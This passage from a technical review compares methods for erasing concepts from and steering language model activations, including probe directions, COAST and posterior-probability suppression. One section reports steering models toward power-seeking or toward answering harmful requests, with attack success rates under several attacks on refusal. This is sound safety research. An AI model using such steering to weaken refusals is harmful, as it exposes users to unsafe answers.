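Akbari and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in real data when they varied the mix of dialects. Erasure reduced accuracy on sentiment more as the imbalance grew, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. But in one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same proportions as in our example. With equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, complete erasure would therefore limit accuracy on sentiment to 70% even if the estimates were perfect.

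Some of the loss in current results is avoidable. The correlation between gender and profession in Bias in Bios is the same whichever model processes the biographies, but supervised Obliviator lost much less accuracy on profession with DeepSeek than with BERT. Simai and colleagues' method then improved on Obliviator using the same activations. The correlation sets a minimum loss, and the model and the erasure method determine how much more is lost.

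## What makes an edit more selective?

No edit can leave thousands of overlapping readouts unchanged, but some of the spill-over from current edits is avoidable. The vector used for the edit may differ from the concept's direction or contain an unwanted component. The edit may also disturb other features more than it needs to, or act on inputs where it isn't needed. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce spill-over by making an SAE's directions more orthogonal, but most other approaches change the edit rather than the representation.

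### A better estimate of the direction

A probe's weights describe how to detect a concept, which is different from how the concept changes an activation. Suppose activations have two entries. Politeness raises the first entry by 4 and doesn't affect the second. Text length, which is unrelated to politeness, shifts both entries by 2 per standard deviation, and each entry has independent noise with variance 1. The difference of means between polite and non-polite texts is then δ = (4, 0). Within each group, both entries have variance 5, and their covariance is 4.

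With these values, the ideal probe weights Σ⁻¹δ point along (5, −4). The probe subtracts part of the second entry to cancel much of the effect of length on the first, so it detects politeness better than the difference of means does. It scores a random polite text above a random impolite one 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the difference of means.

Steering by one unit along the probe's weights adds 0.78 to the first entry and subtracts 0.62 from the second, although politeness has no effect on the second entry. If later layers use that entry to estimate length, the edit changes their estimate too. Steering along the difference of means changes only the first entry. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix recovers this direction, turning (5, −4) into (9, 0). LEACE uses both the vector for reading a concept and the vector that carries it, which *Learning Encoding-Decoding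 Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the decoding direction and the encoding direction.

#### Pattern-based vectors

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this distinction in image models. They predicted each entry of the activation from the label, rather than the label from the activation. The result is a pattern-based concept vector, which equals the difference of means when a concept is either present or absent. To find the true direction, they made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as an added timestamp, and subtracted one activation from the other. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, on three datasets, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's weights were. The support vector machine was better at separating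 images with the concept from those without it.

They then fine-tuned classifiers to ignore an artefact by penalising sensitivity along its vector. One classifier of skin lesions, a ResNet-18, had learned to use timestamps as a shortcut. With a timestamp on every image, its accuracy rose from 54% to 73% after correction with the pattern-based vector and to 60% with the best probe. On images without timestamps, its accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based vector and to 83% with that probe. Both vectors were tested on the same network and artefact, but the pattern-based one corrected the shortcut more completely, so we can't tell which would do less damage if the corrections were equally complete.

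The difference of means still picks up correlated attributes, as it did on the face images in *SWORDBENCH*. If the polite texts in our example were longer by one standard deviation, δ would be (6, 2), and steering along it would also make texts longer.

#### Comparisons at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

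w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Σ is the covariance within the groups. As λ increases, the direction moves from close to the ideal probe to close to the difference of means. The comparison used the same KL divergence on neutral sentences for every direction, so none could do better just by disturbing the model more.

The direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts used for detection matched those used for steering. The comparison did not measure damage to closely related concepts.

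Probes sometimes steer better than the difference of means. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found the usual pattern for deception and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B, with the probe better at detection and the difference of means better at steering. They found the reverse for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. They scaled each vector by the gap between the two groups rather than by its side effects, so this result is more about effectiveness than selectivity.

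### A less damaging path

Even if we know the right direction d, there are many ways to give an activation the desired readout along it. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the one that disturbs other features least. Their method, COAST, scales the activation h and the direction d to length 1, and finds the new activation x that solves

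minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

The constraints fix the length of the activation x and its cosine with the target direction d. If d is the north pole of a sphere, x must lie on one line of latitude, and COAST searches that line for the least damaging point. After the edit, COAST restores the activation's original length.

In this formula, Σ sets the penalty on each change. An edit changes the readout of another feature f by f·(x − h), and the average square of this change over all other features is (x − h)ᵀE[ffᵀ](x − h). Nobody can list all the features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace E[ffᵀ] with E[hhᵀ], the second moment of the activations on ordinary text. If activations are sums of features, this matrix gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active, and it also includes terms for features that are active together.

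In our own example, d is the first of three axes, and we want the edited activation to have a cosine of 0.6 with d. The mean squared activation is 10 on the second axis and 1 on the third. We compare COAST with spherical interpolation, which rotates the activation straight towards d. The damage column leaves out the change along d, which is the same for both methods.

| | Target axis | Loud axis | Quiet axis | Damage |
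|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – |
| Spherical interpolation | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.170 |
| COAST | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.066 |

COAST keeps the change along the loud axis smaller by making a larger change along the quiet one. If both axes had the same weight, it would give the same result as spherical interpolation. The two methods also give the same result if the aim is to minimise the largest possible change to any feature perpendicular to d, or to any feature whose cosine with d is below some small limit.

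#### Results on six benchmarks

Nguyen and colleagues steered four chat models towards answering harmful requests and measured accuracy on six small benchmarks of general ability. When the two methods steered equally well, COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition. In one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the damage measure and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. But the data points came from edits of different strengths. Stronger edits move activations further and lower accuracy, so the plain distance ‖x − h‖² might correlate with accuracy just as well.

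Comparing COAST with spherical interpolation is a better test of Σ, because both methods keep the activation's length fixed. Averaged over steering strengths, their accuracies differed by at most 0.33 percentage points, and each method was ahead in two models. COAST's steering success ranged from 0.7 points below spherical interpolation's to 2.1 points above it. Most of the gain over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed rather than from Σ. The benchmarks don't cover behaviour close to the target, such as how the model handles borderline requests.

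Σ may also protect the wrong axes. Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions in most models lie more along quiet axes than random directions do. If this also holds in the layers that COAST edits, the method shifts changes towards the quiet axes, where many concepts lie.

Minimising this kind of damage can also undo the benefit of a better direction. If the step's length is not fixed, the step that does the least damage for a given change in the readout along d is in the direction Σ⁻¹d, which has the same form as the ideal probe weights. In the politeness example, with Σ as the within-group covariance, the step (1, −0.8) causes damage of 1.8, compared with 5 for (1, 0).

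Which step is more selective depends on how later layers read length. If they use only the second entry, (1, 0) doesn't change the length readout. If they read along the length direction, (1, 1), the step (1, 0) raises the readout by 0.71, while (1, −0.8) raises it by only 0.14. We can't determine from the covariance how later layers read length, so we have to measure each step's effect on the output.

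### Removing an unwanted component

Li and colleagues reduced the effect of steering vectors on refusal by removing the part that lay along the refusal direction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn which direction to remove instead. For a steering vector v and a learned unit vector r, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r

They choose r to make refusals of harmful requests as likely as possible, under two constraints. On prompts about the target behaviour, the output must stay close to what the original vector produces. On harmless prompts, refusals must not become more likely than without steering. During training, each constraint's weight rises when the model violates the constraint and falls when the model satisfies it.

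They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer under seven kinds of attack, three of which they had not used in training. The last row compares the behavioural effect of the corrected vectors with that of the originals.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
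|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Intended effect after the learned correction | 105% | 88% | 113% |

The correction removed most of the harm to safety while keeping most of the intended effect. On harmless requests that look dangerous, the corrected vectors raised refusals by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with no steering. But a perfectly selective edit would not change the attack success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised it by 10.5 points, and the corrected one lowered it by 8.8. The correction made the model safer, but its side effect was almost as large as the original one, in the opposite direction.

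This is possible because subtracting a component can also add something new. If r is at an angle θ to a unit vector v, we can write r = cos θ · v + sin θ · u, with u perpendicular to v. Then

v* = sin²θ · v − sin θ cos θ · u

At 45 degrees, the part along u is half as long as the original vector, and u can be any direction perpendicular to v, including one that strengthens refusal. The general version of the method also rescales v* to the original length, so it can produce any vector of that length within 90 degrees of v. The results show that a nearby vector reduces safety much less than v does, but they don't show that v consisted of a useful part and a harmful part.

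Li and Kasneci also compared removing one direction with removing subspaces of two, four or eight dimensions, and one direction gave the best balance. We can infer little from this about how many dimensions refusal has, because removing a subspace from a single vector just subtracts the vector's projection onto that subspace. Removing only the projection's direction would give the same result, so the differences must come from training.

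Dropping both constraints for one vector in Llama raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 percentage points and reversed the intended effect. The constraints protect only refusal and the target behaviour, so the correction could have side effects on other behaviour.

#### Splitting a vector into parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to find the parts of a vector before deciding what to remove. They match each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and take the difference. They then train a small SAE with 16 directions, about four of them active at a time, on these differences. The decoder has no constant offset, so the SAE rewrites each difference as a sum of these directions with nonnegative coefficients. They label each direction by steering with it and having a language model describe how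 the text has changed.

In one model, a vector for medical text split into directions for cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. The researchers measured consistency by having a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer and comparing these names across 128 instructions. On average, the directions that passed their filter were more consistent than the difference of means in seven of eight settings. Filtering randomly chosen activation differences in the same way accounted for part of this advantage. In another test, removing a component that opposed a vector's purpose made the vector more effective, mainly in the earlier of the two layers tested.

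These comparisons used vectors of equal length. But a consistent effect may not be selective. For example, a direction could add medical terms to every answer and also make every answer less accurate. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the directions can also overlap, so removing one may remove part of another.

### Acting only where the concept is present

Ablation treats every activation in the same way, even if a particular readout has nothing to do with the target concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, weaken each entry of an activation, or each SAE coefficient, according to how likely it is that the concept caused its value. If x is the value and f(x | c) is how often concept c produces values near x, then

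π(x) = f(x | target) / Σ f(x | c)

where the sum covers all the concepts in the dataset. The edited value is (1 − π(x))x. Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean stay the same, because the estimates are unreliable there.

Suppose the dataset contains news about sports, business, science and world affairs, and we want to remove sports. One coefficient is 10, and the density at that value is 0.08 for sports, 0.01 for business, 0.01 for science and 0 for world affairs. Then π = 0.8, and the edit reduces the coefficient to 2. If all four densities were equal, π would be 0.25 and the edit would reduce the coefficient only to 7.5.

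The formula assumes that all concepts are equally common. If only 1% of the texts were about sports and the rest were split evenly among the other topics, the correct probability in the first case would be 0.11 instead of 0.8, and the coefficient should fall only to 8.9. The method would therefore weaken many coefficients more than necessary when the target concept is rare.

The table compares the method with two others, using one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. AURA reduces each coefficient by a fixed factor that depends on how well it detects the concept. Full masking sets the most relevant coefficients to zero. The accuracy columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell for the target class and, on average, for the other classes.

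| Method | Parts of speech: target / others | Perplexity increase | News topics: target / others | Perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 58 / 28 | 0.34 | 62 / 2 | 0.23 |
| AURA | 62 / 21 | 0.36 | 59 / 2 | 0.59 |
| Full masking | 68 / 68 | 1.71 | 67 / 7 | 4.76 |

The posterior-probability method increased perplexity the least in all 25 Gemma settings, which covered five datasets and edits to either the model itself or one of four SAEs. AURA was more often the best at lowering accuracy on the target class without lowering it as much on the others. In a version of DeepSeek-R1, the posterior-probability method increased perplexity the least in eight of ten settings.

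Fereidouni and colleagues used the same layer and token for every method, but they didn't match the methods on how completely they removed the target concept. For parts of speech in Gemma itself, the posterior-probability method lowered accuracy on the target by 28 points, while full masking lowered it by 71, so some of the posterior-probability method's lower perplexity comes from its weaker edit. They also edited only the final layer, at the token that predicts the label, so we don't know how later layers would respond to the same edit at an earlier layer.

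Selectively weakening values can't separate concepts that produce similar values. Edits were more selective where the concepts' distributions of values overlapped less. The correlation between the separation of the distributions and the difference in accuracy loss was 0.77, averaged over four methods of partial suppression. Differences in overlap may explain why the other parts of speech lost so much accuracy while the other news topics lost so little.

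#### Steering only selected inputs

We can also make a whole edit conditional, as with the gated edits described earlier. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering models to say "I don't know" in answer to trivia questions. They used a probe to identify questions the model would probably get wrong, and steered along the difference of means only on those questions. They compared this with steering on every question, at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers.

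For wrong answers that the model didn't give consistently, steering with the gate increased abstentions by 29 percentage points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma. Without the gate, the increases were 25, 12 and 15 points, so the gate made the most difference in Qwen. The comparison held the loss of correct answers equal, but not other possible side effects on the questions that triggered steering.
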